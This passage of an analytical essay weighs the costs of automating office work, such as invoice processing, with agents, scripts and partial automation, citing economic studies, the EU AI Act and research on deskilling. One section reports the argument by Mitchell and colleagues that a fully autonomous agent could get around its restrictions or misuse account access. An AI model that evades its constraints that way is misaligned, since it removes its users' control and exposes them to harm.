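Trooskens and colleagues tested several systems on 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans, from hundreds of vendors. A program that searched for fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right. A fixed workflow that called a model to read each field got 80.0%, the same as handing the whole invoice to the model. On the separate lines of an invoice, the workflow scored 80.4% and the model alone scored 74.5%. Two popular frameworks for building agents did no better than the workflow on either measure. Several of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, the company behind the workflow method, so an independent test would be welcome. Even the best systems got a fifth of the key fields wrong, so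 a firm with invoices like these would still have to check them.

So the objection is very strong against scripts without a model and weaker against workflows that contain one. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a case study on changing the programs of industrial robots, explains why. A rule-based program needs separate code for each corner case and combination of cases, while the model handled many years of varied material without anyone listing the cases. The tasks were still simple enough for a conventional program, but the researchers expected that writing one for more complex tasks would take prohibitive effort.

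In the workshop example, each percentage point of exceptions adds five cents to the script's average cost per invoice. The script costs as much as the agent when about a third of the invoices are exceptions. Repairs also raise the script's cost per invoice, especially when the volume is low. The table assumes the $600 script, an agent that costs $1.70 per invoice, and 150 invoices a month except in the last row.

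| Situation | Script, full cost per invoice | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 4% exceptions, no repairs | $0.21 | 403 invoices |
| 20% exceptions | $1.01 | 870 invoices |
| Repairs at $100 a month | $0.88 | 729 invoices |
| 20% exceptions and repairs at $100 a month | $1.68 | about 25,700 invoices, or 14 years |
| 20 invoices a month, repairs at $30 a month | $1.71 | never |

Either problem alone delays break-even by only a few months, but together they make the script a poor investment. In the last row, the script would lose money even if she got it for free.

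An invoice layout also has to last long enough to recover the cost of adapting the script to it. If a programmer charges $150 to adapt the script after a change, the script has to process 101 invoices before the next change to recover that sum. If a coding agent makes the repair for $15, the script has to process only 11.

Some changes don't break a script. In another exercise by Průcha and colleagues, the fields of a web form moved between rounds. The script still completed all ten runs because its developer knew the fields would move. The agent also found the right fields, but its software froze before it could finish.

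Agents also need maintenance. McKinsey reports that firms often have to adjust agents in production every couple of days, as models, company systems and business requirements change. If an agent needs as much repair as a script, their maintenance costs cancel out and the first two rows of the table apply. An agent probably handles a redesigned web page better than a script does, but there is little evidence of how much repair work this saves over a year. The portal in the Brazilian test never changed, and the invoice exercise lasted only ten runs.

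### Agents that write tools and handle the exceptions

The usual reply to the objection is to combine agents with narrow tools. An agent writes the tool, the tool does the routine work, and an agent or a person handles whatever the tool rejects.

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes such a system for web pages. A model reads a trimmed copy of the page once and writes a list of browser actions. A person reviews the list, and an ordinary program then runs it as often as needed without calling the model. The model produced a workable list in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings and in 8 of 10 attempts at filling in complicated forms. Each attempt cost less than ten cents. Chundru estimates that an agent would cost $150 to collect 500 profiles, or $15 if it could reuse most of what it had already read.

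Chundru works for Selfotix, an automation company, and the agent's costs are estimates. The $150 assumes 50 million tokens at about $3 per million. At the light model's price, the same tokens would cost $10. That is still at least a hundred times the cost of the list, although an owner might not care much about saving $10.

The owner has to check whether a script written this way is right, and she may not be able to read it. In the function-calling test by Trooskens and colleagues, 16 of 400 generated programs ran without any error message but returned wrong values. Comparing their output with known answers caught all 16. The owner could check an invoice script the same way, against the workshop's 1,800 hand-filed invoices. This makes invoices an unusually good job for a machine-written tool, since few of her other chores come with known answers.

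Coding agents may also be worse at repairing a script than at writing it. UiPath, which sells RPA software, tells customers that coding agents are good at writing new, well-structured workflows but weaker on complex or fragile selectors, the rules a script uses to find a button or field on the screen. Selectors are also the parts most likely to break when a supplier redesigns its website, so the $15 estimate for a repair is less certain than the $60 estimate for the build.

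Agents already write many small scripts and discard them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one coding agent rewrote similar scripts on 51 to 68% of its tasks, depending on the configuration, and that these scripts accounted for 8 to 10% of its costs. Another agent with better editing tools did so on 21% of tasks, and the scripts accounted for about 1% of its costs. Saving the useful scripts would reduce the first agent's costs but make little difference to the second's.

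People who use agents for repetitive work seem to want something similar. The participants in *ReUseIt* (2025) spent considerable time watching screen recordings to find out where a web agent had gone wrong, and some doubted they would make that effort for their own tasks. They were willing to correct a workflow if the corrections carried over to later runs.

According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established commercial RPA and workflow platforms now let users insert an agent as one block in a fixed sequence, for example to draft a reply to a customer or send a message to the right employee.

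*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes the most complete example, a Microsoft system that handles tens of thousands of network faults a month in Azure, the company's cloud service. A new kind of fault goes to an agent, which can investigate freely but needs a person's approval before it changes anything. When a solution has worked at least ten times, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, the system turns it into a workflow that calls a model only to interpret or classify information. Once the workflow has run successfully at least 50 times and undergone further tests and a human review of its logic, the system replaces it with plain code.

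After eight months, plain code handled about 45% of the faults, mixed workflows 30% and agents 25%. The cost per fault fell by more than 70% while the number of faults roughly doubled, so the total bill fell by at least 40%. The change in the mix is enough to explain the lower cost per fault. Because a mixed workflow uses about a tenth as many tokens as an agent, the new mix would cost 28% as much per fault as before. Nearly nine-tenths of that cost comes from the quarter of faults that agents still handle.

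The system can also move work back to a model. When a software update changed the format of a command's output, the code for one kind of fault stopped working. The system sent those faults to a mixed workflow, which could read the new format, and returned to plain code after a series of successful runs. Malik works on the system himself, and he compares its costs before and after the change without a control group. The system also has far more repetition to learn from than most offices, where a chore done twice a year would take five years to reach ten successes.

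An agent that handles exceptions would save the workshop little money. When 20% of invoices are exceptions, the owner's time on them costs $1.00 per invoice, averaged over all invoices. If the agent tries each exception at $1.70 and resolves half of them, leaving the rest to her, the average cost falls to 84 cents, a saving of $24 a month. With 4% exceptions, the saving is less than $5 a month. The agent has to resolve more than about a third of the exceptions to save any money, and exceptions are usually the hardest invoices.

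### Many services or one general agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied similar reasoning to AI far more capable than today's. He thought researchers had been too quick to picture advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals. AI development produces systems that perform tasks for people, and he expected a large collection of these services to provide general intelligence together. Sotala (2020) quotes a definition of a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Such a service can still know as much as any general agent. A superhuman translator, for example, would qualify, although it would need to know a great deal about history and science.

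Drexler's collection of services includes one that develops new services, so it can grow to cover tasks nobody planned for. A coding agent that writes an invoice script for $60 is a modest example. His argument makes it plausible that people could have very capable AI without giving one agent access to everything, but it doesn't establish that they would choose to. Gwern's argument about competition still applies wherever the person coordinating the services slows them down. Some goals are also hard to divide into bounded results. If the owner wants more customers, someone has to decide which services to use and when to stop, and those decisions may be the work she most wants to hand over.

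Narrow tools are also hard to justify for the rare chores described in the case for wide delegation. Coding agents make it cheaper to build a separate tool for each chore, but not cheap enough. The general-purpose assistant does such a chore for $8.50, including the owner's time. Even if a $60 tool cost nothing to run and needed no checking, it would take eight uses to pay for itself, or four years for a chore that comes up twice a year.

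## The case for automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people

The workshop's invoice script stops on 4% of invoices, or 72 a year, and the owner deals with those herself. She could pay a programmer to automate them too. Suppose they come from 12 suppliers with odd layouts, each sending six invoices a year. At ten minutes per invoice, each supplier takes up $30 of her time a year. The programmer charges $150 to adapt the script to one layout, so the supplier would have to keep that layout for five years for her to recover the cost. She is probably better off continuing to process these invoices herself.

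In partial automation, a machine does part of a task and people do the rest. Its supporters think it is often the best permanent arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation, because automating the last few percent of a task tends to cost far more than it saves.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. The researchers, most of them at MIT and IBM, studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Experiments in this field can measure how much accuracy a given amount of data and computing produces.

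### Why the last few percent are expensive

Li and colleagues took an image model with some general training and fine-tuned it, which means training it further for a particular job. They varied the number of categories it had to tell apart from 2 to 500, the example images per category from 13 to 1,300, and its size from about 7,000 parameters to 88 million. They then fitted a formula to 4,000 results:

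*remaining uncertainty = K × (α/Dᵃ + β/Tᵇ + σ/Mᶜ + G)*

*D* is the amount of data, *T* is the number of training steps and *M* is the size of the model. The other numbers come from the experiment. More data shrinks the first term, but each doubling removes less than the one before. The same is true of training steps and model size. The formula explained about 96% of the variation in results that the researchers had set aside for testing.

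They used it to compare a small training run with a medium one that had four times the data, five times the steps and a model 20 times as large. Computation grows with steps times model size, so the medium run needed about 100 times as much. On a job with two categories, the medium run raised the share of human work that the AI could replace from 80% to 91%. On a job with 500 categories, the share rose from 35% to 75%. So the harder job still had a lot to gain from extra spending, while further gains on the easier one were already expensive. Economists call such a cost convex, meaning that each further gain costs more than the last.

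### From accuracy to hours saved

A firm pays for hours, so it needs to know how much working time a given level of accuracy saves. Li and colleagues convert accuracy into time using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a person needs to find the right answer, if the questions are well chosen. It takes one question to decide between two equally likely answers, and about nine for 500. The average falls when some answers are much more likely than others, because the person can ask about those first.

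Suppose the owner files each invoice under one of 64 accounts, all equally likely. That takes six questions. An AI that narrows the choice to four accounts leaves her two questions, so it has done four-sixths of the work, or 67%. But people don't reach certainty either. If her own filing usually leaves half a question's worth of doubt, the whole job amounts to only 5.5 questions, and the AI has done 73% of it. In general:

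*share of labour saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after the AI) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty a competent worker leaves)*

Once the AI leaves no more uncertainty than a competent worker would, the share reaches 100%.

This assumes that every question takes equally long. Li and colleagues cite as support the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from the 1950s that people's reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of the choice, and later studies of reading and simple decisions. Expert judgment may not follow this pattern. The owner can tell at a glance that an invoice is for timber rather than insurance, but she may have to phone the supplier to find out which of two orders it belongs to. If the last questions take longest, an AI that answers the first four saves less than 67% of her time.

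### Where a firm should stop

In the economic model, the firm compares the wage bill without AI to this sum:

*total cost = wage bill × [(1 − δ) + δ × (1 − r)] + cost of the AI*

Here δ is the share of the task the AI could in principle take over, and *r* is the share of that part it does take over. For example, δ is below 1 for a vision system that inspects trucks, because a driver inspecting a truck also listens to the engine. The firm should keep improving the AI as long as the next improvement saves more in wages than it costs.

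In a made-up example, a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task, every part of which could be automated. If it automates a share *x*, it saves 100*x* thousand dollars, and the AI costs 5/(1 − *x*) thousand.

| Share automated | Wages saved | Cost of the AI | Net gain, one firm | Net gain per firm, ten sharing the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 |
| 78% | $78,000 | $22,700 | $55,300 | $75,700 |
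| 90% | $90,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $85,000 |
| 93% | $93,000 | $71,400 | $21,600 | $85,900 |
| 99% | $99,000 | $500,000 | −$401,000 | $49,000 |

Each additional percentage point automated saves the same $1,000 but costs more than the last. The saving and the cost are equal when 5/(1 − *x*)² = 100, so 1 − *x* is about 0.22 and the best share to automate is about 78%. If ten firms with the same task split the cost of one system, each pays 0.5/(1 − *x*) and the best share rises to about 93%. The share left to people falls only by a factor of about three, from 22% to 7%, because it varies with the square root of the cost.

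By the same arithmetic, it can be best not to automate at all. If the task cost the firm only $20,000 a year, it could at best break even, by automating half the task to save $10,000 and spending $10,000 on the AI. If the task cost less than that, automating any of it would lose money.

This curve overstates the cost of full automation, because the AI only has to match a person who also makes mistakes. The cost becomes infinite as *x* approaches 1, so automating the whole task never pays. Suppose instead that the cost is 5/(1.05 − *x*) thousand dollars, so that automating everything costs $100,000. A single firm should then automate 83% of the task. But if 20 firms split the cost, the last point of automation costs each of them no more than it saves, and they should automate the whole task.

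### Eleven percent of pay, or nearly all of it

To see how often each outcome would occur in the American economy, Li and colleagues examined 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, taken from a government database of what workers do. They surveyed 3,778 people in 2023 about how often workers make mistakes on these tasks and how often someone guessing blindly would. The team recruited these respondents, whom the paper calls domain experts, through an online survey platform and relied on their own reports of how familiar they were with the work. The team used GPT-4o, an AI model, to estimate how many separate judgments each task involves, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

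The more judgments a task involves, the more accurate an AI must be on each one to do the whole task as well as a person. A truck driver's inspection involves about 20 judgments, such as whether the oil level is adequate. If drivers get 5% of inspections wrong, an AI that replaces them can get only about 0.25% of the individual judgments wrong if it is to match them.

The researchers estimate that engineering one system costs about $3.5 million over five years, excluding data and computing. They base this figure on a single IBM project that forecast time series and did not involve images. At that cost, a firm that builds its own system has to save more than $700,000 a year in wages on one task just to cover the engineers. Hardly any firm can save that much, and the researchers estimate that more than 99.99% of firms automate none of these tasks. The few that do are large.

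When each firm builds its own system, automation is worth its cost for 10.8% of the pay that goes to visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. So where firms automate, most of the saving comes from partial automation, as its supporters claim.

The figure rises when firms share a system, to 96.7% if one system serves a whole industry group and 99.6% if one serves the whole economy. In the economy-wide case, full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points, leaving less than 4 for partial automation. Li and colleagues describe this case as an upper bound. Even in that case, the savings come to less than 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't visual.

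Task complexity still matters when firms share AI systems. If each industry group shared one system, AI would take over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all through full automation, because most of their visual tasks involve fewer than ten categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time counting and identifying plants and animals, which involves around 250 categories. AI would save them 6% of their working time, all through partial automation.

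### When one weak step spoils the result

Li and colleagues evaluate each task on its own, but the value of one task can depend on another. If the workshop matches an invoice to the wrong order, paying it promptly doesn't help. Economists describe such work with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the steps, so one bad step ruins it. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor as saying that when a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps left to people become more valuable.

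Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who no longer has to do one step can spend the time on the others. Suppose the owner matches invoices, queries differences and makes payments, and gets each step right 90% of the time. About 73% of invoices then go through without a mistake. If a machine takes over the matching and is also right 90% of the time, she has more time for the other two steps. If that raises her accuracy on each of them to 95%, about 81% of invoices go through without a mistake. With the same improvement in her steps, even a machine that is worse at matching than she is would improve the result, as long as it is right more than about 81% of the time.

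This is a good argument for automating part of a task, and it doesn't depend on the price of accuracy. It also means that judging steps one at a time is risky. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may need to automate several steps together to benefit, even when the machines improve gradually. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, so forecasts that add up how exposed each task is to automation will overstate how many people lose their work.

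Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, studies a task with two essential parts. People and machines can replace one another in each part, except under partial automation, when only people can do the second.

Suppose a task has two parts of equal weight, and neither is a good replacement for the other (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Output is then 2 ÷ (1/first part + 1/second part), which equals 1 when both parts are at 1. If machines multiply the first part by 10 while a person keeps doing the second at the old rate, output rises to 1.82. If they multiply it by 100, output rises to 1.98, and it can never exceed 2. The person's part now limits output, and its share of income rises from 50% to 91% and then 99%.

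If machines can do both parts of a task, output no longer depends on people and can keep growing as machines improve, while people's share of income falls towards zero. People and machines then change from complements, where more machines make human work more valuable, to substitutes. Growiec concludes that rising wages and stable employment are safe only while full automation is technically impossible.

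His examples are Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, and Instagram, which began with a team of 15 and sold for more than a billion dollars in 2012. He also contrasts the bookseller Borders with Amazon, which he says puts a book in a customer's hand without any human input. That is an exaggeration, because many people work in Amazon's warehouses and deliver its parcels. Instagram also relied on phones and networks built by other companies' workers. The examples show that a new business can need far fewer people than an old one, but they don't isolate the moment when the last human step disappears.

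The switch means the workshop owner and an employee may want different things. If a bookkeeper handled the invoices, a machine that did 96% of them would make her judgment on the rest more valuable, but one that did them all would compete with her for the job. The owner saves money either way. For the owner, the bottleneck created by the remaining human work is a reason to automate further, as Gwern argues from Amdahl's law.

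### The cost of passing work back and forth

These calculations all leave out the extra work created by handing a task over. When the script gives the owner an invoice it cannot match, she has to find the order, see what the script has already tried and work out what went wrong. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* describes the same problem when a job is split between workers, because each person who receives a piece of it has to reconstruct the earlier work.

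Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how automating a step that a person does better can still be worthwhile. They assume that when AI carries out consecutive steps, which they call a chain, a person checks only the result of the last one. For example, a data scientist who asks an AI to draft a report could also have it find the data and run the analysis. Checking the report would take the same effort, although the AI would be more likely to fail at the longer job.

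Suppose each invoice goes through three steps: reading it, choosing an account and matching it with the order. Checking any piece of AI work takes the owner 90 seconds, while choosing the account herself takes one minute, so she is better off doing that step herself if it is considered alone. But if she keeps it, she also has to check the AI's reading before it and its matching after it, and spends four minutes per invoice. If the AI does all three steps, she checks only once. Even if this causes failures on an extra 10% of invoices, and each failure takes five minutes to repair, she spends an average of two minutes per invoice.

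The advantage depends on one check at the end being as good as several along the way, and on the owner still making that check carefully. If the total can look correct even when an account is wrong, she will have to check earlier steps too, and the advantage will be smaller.

Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on what people use AI for with the order of steps in business processes and occupations. The steps that AI carries out tend to be adjacent, and when similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the one whose neighboring steps it also does. AI does fewer steps in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered than in workflows where the same number are clustered. These findings are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of tasks for occupations, but the results were consistent for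 business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order.

Automating only part of a cluster of steps can also lose most of the benefit. *Workflows and Automation* considers tasks that teach workers something they need for related tasks. If the owner learns the prices she needs to query a supplier by matching invoices, she may keep matching some invoices by hand even when a machine could do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

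Hand-over costs matter more when the best mix of people and AI is close to full automation. In the second version of the made-up example, a single firm gains $60,300 a year from the best mix and nothing from full automation, so the mix is worthwhile even if hand-over costs are high. If ten firms share the system, the best mix leaves 2% of the work to people and gains each firm $90,900 a year, compared with $90,000 for full automation. If handing over that 2% costs a firm more than about $900 a year, full automation is the better choice.

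The owner can avoid most of these costs by dividing the work by invoice instead of by step. The script either finishes an invoice or leaves all of it to her, so she never has to take over partway through. Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) that supports this kind of division. It found that it is best to let AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Once the cases are divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions adds little, because people underuse the predictions and put in less effort when the AI seems confident.

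### Does partial automation last?

General-purpose agents weaken the estimates by Li and colleagues, because the workshop doesn't have to pay $3.5 million to build one. The developer has already spread that cost over very many customers, so the owner's position is much closer to the economy-wide case, where full automation is the better choice, than to that of a single firm. Li and colleagues make this comparison themselves and name OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies that already sell shared AI services.

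They reply that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a transitional phase. Lower costs will make more automation worthwhile, but the last part of a task will still cost disproportionately more than the rest. They expect the same to hold for language models, which also improve with diminishing returns.

Applied to shared vision systems, this claim is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 95.8%. Diminishing returns make the last few percent expensive, but a large enough group of customers can pay for them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result for a whole economy. In its model, machines become more productive as data accumulates, and if data grows without limit, the economy ends up fully automated even when tasks depend on one another. That result assumes an unlimited time horizon, though, so it is little help in predicting any particular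 decade.

The estimates are also hard to apply to office work, and could err in either direction. They cover classification, where one answer from a fixed list is right, but a task such as replying to an angry supplier has too many possible answers to list easily. The model also values AI only for the labour it saves at human accuracy, and leaves out any gain from work that is better than a person's. On the other hand, an agent may make as many mistakes as a person but much more expensive ones, which would be a reason to keep people on tasks that the model would automate fully.

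The reply is stronger for whole jobs. In the estimates, AI takes over nearly all of security screeners' visual work but leaves them three-quarters of their working time, because their other tasks aren't visual. An agent that can also write, plan and make phone calls may take over more of those tasks, so how much is left to people depends on how quickly agents become able to do more kinds of work.

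The case for partial automation is also stronger when a developer cannot spread the cost across customers. No other customer has the workshop's 12 suppliers with unusual layouts, so the owner has to pay to automate each layout herself. If cheaper AI lets a coding agent adapt the script for $15 instead of $150, each layout pays for itself in six months, and she should automate all 12. But a supplier who sends one invoice a year takes up only $5 of her time, so that layout would still have to last three years to recover the $15. She might reasonably go from 96% to 99% and then stop.

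## The case for limits that hold whatever the saving

The workshop owner handles a few invoices herself only because automating them would cost too much. Some people believe that certain decisions should stay with a person even if an agent could make them for almost nothing.

Suppose 80 people apply to become the workshop's apprentice. At ten minutes each, reading the applications would take the owner more than 13 hours, worth $400. An agent could reject 75 applicants for a few dollars. If it rejected the best one, she might never find out, and much of the loss would fall on that applicant, whose interests her calculation leaves out. One reason for her to keep the decision is that nobody can estimate such losses well, though better evidence could overcome that objection. Another is that she owes the applicants a decision made by a person, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

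### Five levels of agent and fourteen values

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their limit on risk. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, sort agents by how much of a program the model controls. (Feng and colleagues sorted them by the user's role.)

| Level | What the model decides | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
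| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarizes an invoice on the screen |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It marks an invoice "record" or "query" |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what details | It chooses the payment function and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | It records, queries and pays until the pile is finished |
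| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program to log in to a supplier's website, and runs it |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" groups claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies, product pages and news articles under 14 values, and assesses how greater autonomy affects each one. It finds both new benefits and new risks for assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. An agent can save time, for example, but someone may have to untangle a long series of its errors. Greater autonomy mainly adds risk for the other nine values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For example, an agent given access to a bank account so that it can shop for its user could also empty the account.

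Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at the fifth level because an agent at that level writes and runs its own code. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might open a security hole no developer foresaw or get around its restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, since some failures could kill people. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control. Some researchers reply that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over that too.

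The limit is harder to apply than it looks because the paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways. In the text, it is an agent that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels leaves out that condition. Under the table's definition, the agents that translated Bun were fully autonomous, and so is any coding agent that writes and tests an invoice script. Under the text's definition, an agent that runs its code in a sealed environment might be acceptable. The text's definition seems more sensible, because a ban based on the table would cover a large part of today's programming work, including harmless scripts.

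The argument also lists risks and benefits without measuring them. Counting nine values against five gives the owner little basis for judging whether the fifth level is worse for her than the fourth. Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible actions. But the computers had only displayed a warning, as systems at the lowest level do. The danger came from what people might do in response, so limiting certain actions may protect people better than limiting certain kinds of agent.

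### Someone to answer for the decision

If the owner's agent pays the wrong supplier, she can pay the right one, who has little reason to care how the mistake happened. But someone rejected for an apprenticeship may want her to explain her reasons, listen to objections, and be open to changing her mind. She can't do much of this if she never read the application.

If an agent rejects the applicant, the owner is the only person at the workshop who can answer for it, so she needs to know enough to explain the rejection as well as her choice of agent. Managers often answer for decisions they did not make, but they can ask the employee what happened, and the employee can also be held to account. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about weapons that engage targets without meaningful human control, where far more is at stake.

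This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the agent is. It applies only to decisions that someone has a right to question, and few people would claim that right over the filing of an invoice. It also allows the agent to help with the decision. If the agent summarizes the applications and the owner spends four minutes on each instead of ten, she still saves $240 of the $400, so keeping the decision costs her $160.

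### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this argument law. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Another article requires firms that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

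Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. There, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that only processes invoices would normally fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not stop the owner from letting it run alone.

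A common objection to requiring human approval is that it may add nothing. If the owner approves 75 rejections without reading them, the applicants are no better off, and she takes the blame for decisions she didn't really make. She could avoid this by judging each application before she sees the agent's recommendation, but then the agent would save her very little time.

### Seventeen approvals after midnight

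Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, describes a chief financial officer (CFO) who approves 17 recommendations from agents after midnight, before an earnings call. Schrage asks whether the decisions reflect the priorities the CFO set for the quarter or just a tired person's wish to clear the queue.

Schrage builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1978 about people who take precautions against their own later wishes, for example by hiding their cigarettes. An agent that follows the latest instruction favors what the user wants at that moment over what they wanted earlier. Schrage adds that every delegated decision strengthens some of a person's abilities and weakens others. Over the years, delegation therefore affects how well people judge things for themselves, which a count of hours saved would miss.

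One of his remedies is an agent charter, a set of standing instructions about what the agent may do, what it should question and when it must ask. Suppose the CFO has told the agent to flag any supplier renewal that costs over 5% more. At 11 p.m., the CFO orders it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the CFO before obeying or refusing. The owner could set a similar rule that no money goes to a new account until she has phoned the supplier. The agent could then remind her of the rule on a busy Friday evening.

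His other remedy, "reflective escrow", is more demanding. The agent completes the work but withholds it until the person submits a revised instruction that changes an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the measure of success. Schrage would reserve this for decisions with serious consequences. Even then, someone who gave the right instruction the first time would have to invent a change to get the work.

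The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Schrage is a fellow, describes his approach as theoretical. He predicts that people who use agents to avoid deliberation and people who use them to deliberate better will diverge over the next decade. He expects the first group to report real gains in satisfaction and productivity, so neither measure would reveal the loss he has in mind. He proposes tracking how often people change an agent's suggestions, but he acknowledges that a CFO who revises one of 17 recommendations, and so accepts 94% of them, could be either justifiably trusting a good agent or not paying attention. Only the later results of the decisions could distinguish the two, and he has not yet collected any.

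He also takes seriously the objection that constant reflection would be exhausting and might itself wear down people's capacity to act. He would leave most work alone and apply these methods to strategy, professional judgment, long-term commitments and the development of skills. That is sensible, but it leaves much of the workshop's paperwork open to delegation.

### What workers want to keep

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked workers which tasks they would hand over to AI agents. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 people in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from a US government database. Participants rated only tasks they knew, after talking about their work and considering whether they enjoyed each task and feared for their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what agents could do.

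Workers rated how much they wanted each task fully automated on a five-point scale, and the average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1%. The average was four or more for only 7.1% of tasks and two or less for only 6.2%. The most common reason for favoring automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

The researchers also introduced a Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input. At H3 person and agent are equal partners who do better together than alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and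 less on about a quarter.

These results don't establish that workers want fixed limits, because the question was how much collaboration with the AI a worker would need to complete the task "effectively". Someone who answered H4 may just have expected the agent to fail alone. In the spoken interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work. Of these, 45% mainly distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% missed human qualities in it. So about 13% of all participants were mainly concerned about accuracy or reliability, which better agents might resolve, while fewer than 5% mentioned the lack of human qualities.

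Shao and colleagues write that higher levels on the scale are not inherently better. They label tasks that agents can do but workers want to keep "red light", and recommend caution, not a ban. The survey is a good reason to ask a bookkeeper before automating the parts of her job she enjoys, but it provides much less support for a rule that would hold even if she wanted to give them up.

### Practice for the rare failure

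Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, gave a reason for limits that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand get out of practice, but an emergency demands more skill than ordinary running. More reliable automation gives them less practice, so they need more training. Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned beforehand, which later operators won't have. She suggested short periods of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

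The same could happen at the workshop. The invoice script leaves 72 difficult invoices a year to the owner, who has matched thousands of easy ones. A bookkeeper she hires in five years would start on the difficult ones without that practice.

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to spot polyps in the bowel. Once the centers had the AI, they switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the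 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. A simple lack of practice seems an unlikely explanation, since the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If the effect is real, they may have become used to waiting for the AI to flag something.

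AI may not have caused the fall, though. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. Detection of advanced adenomas barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and called this study an early signal.

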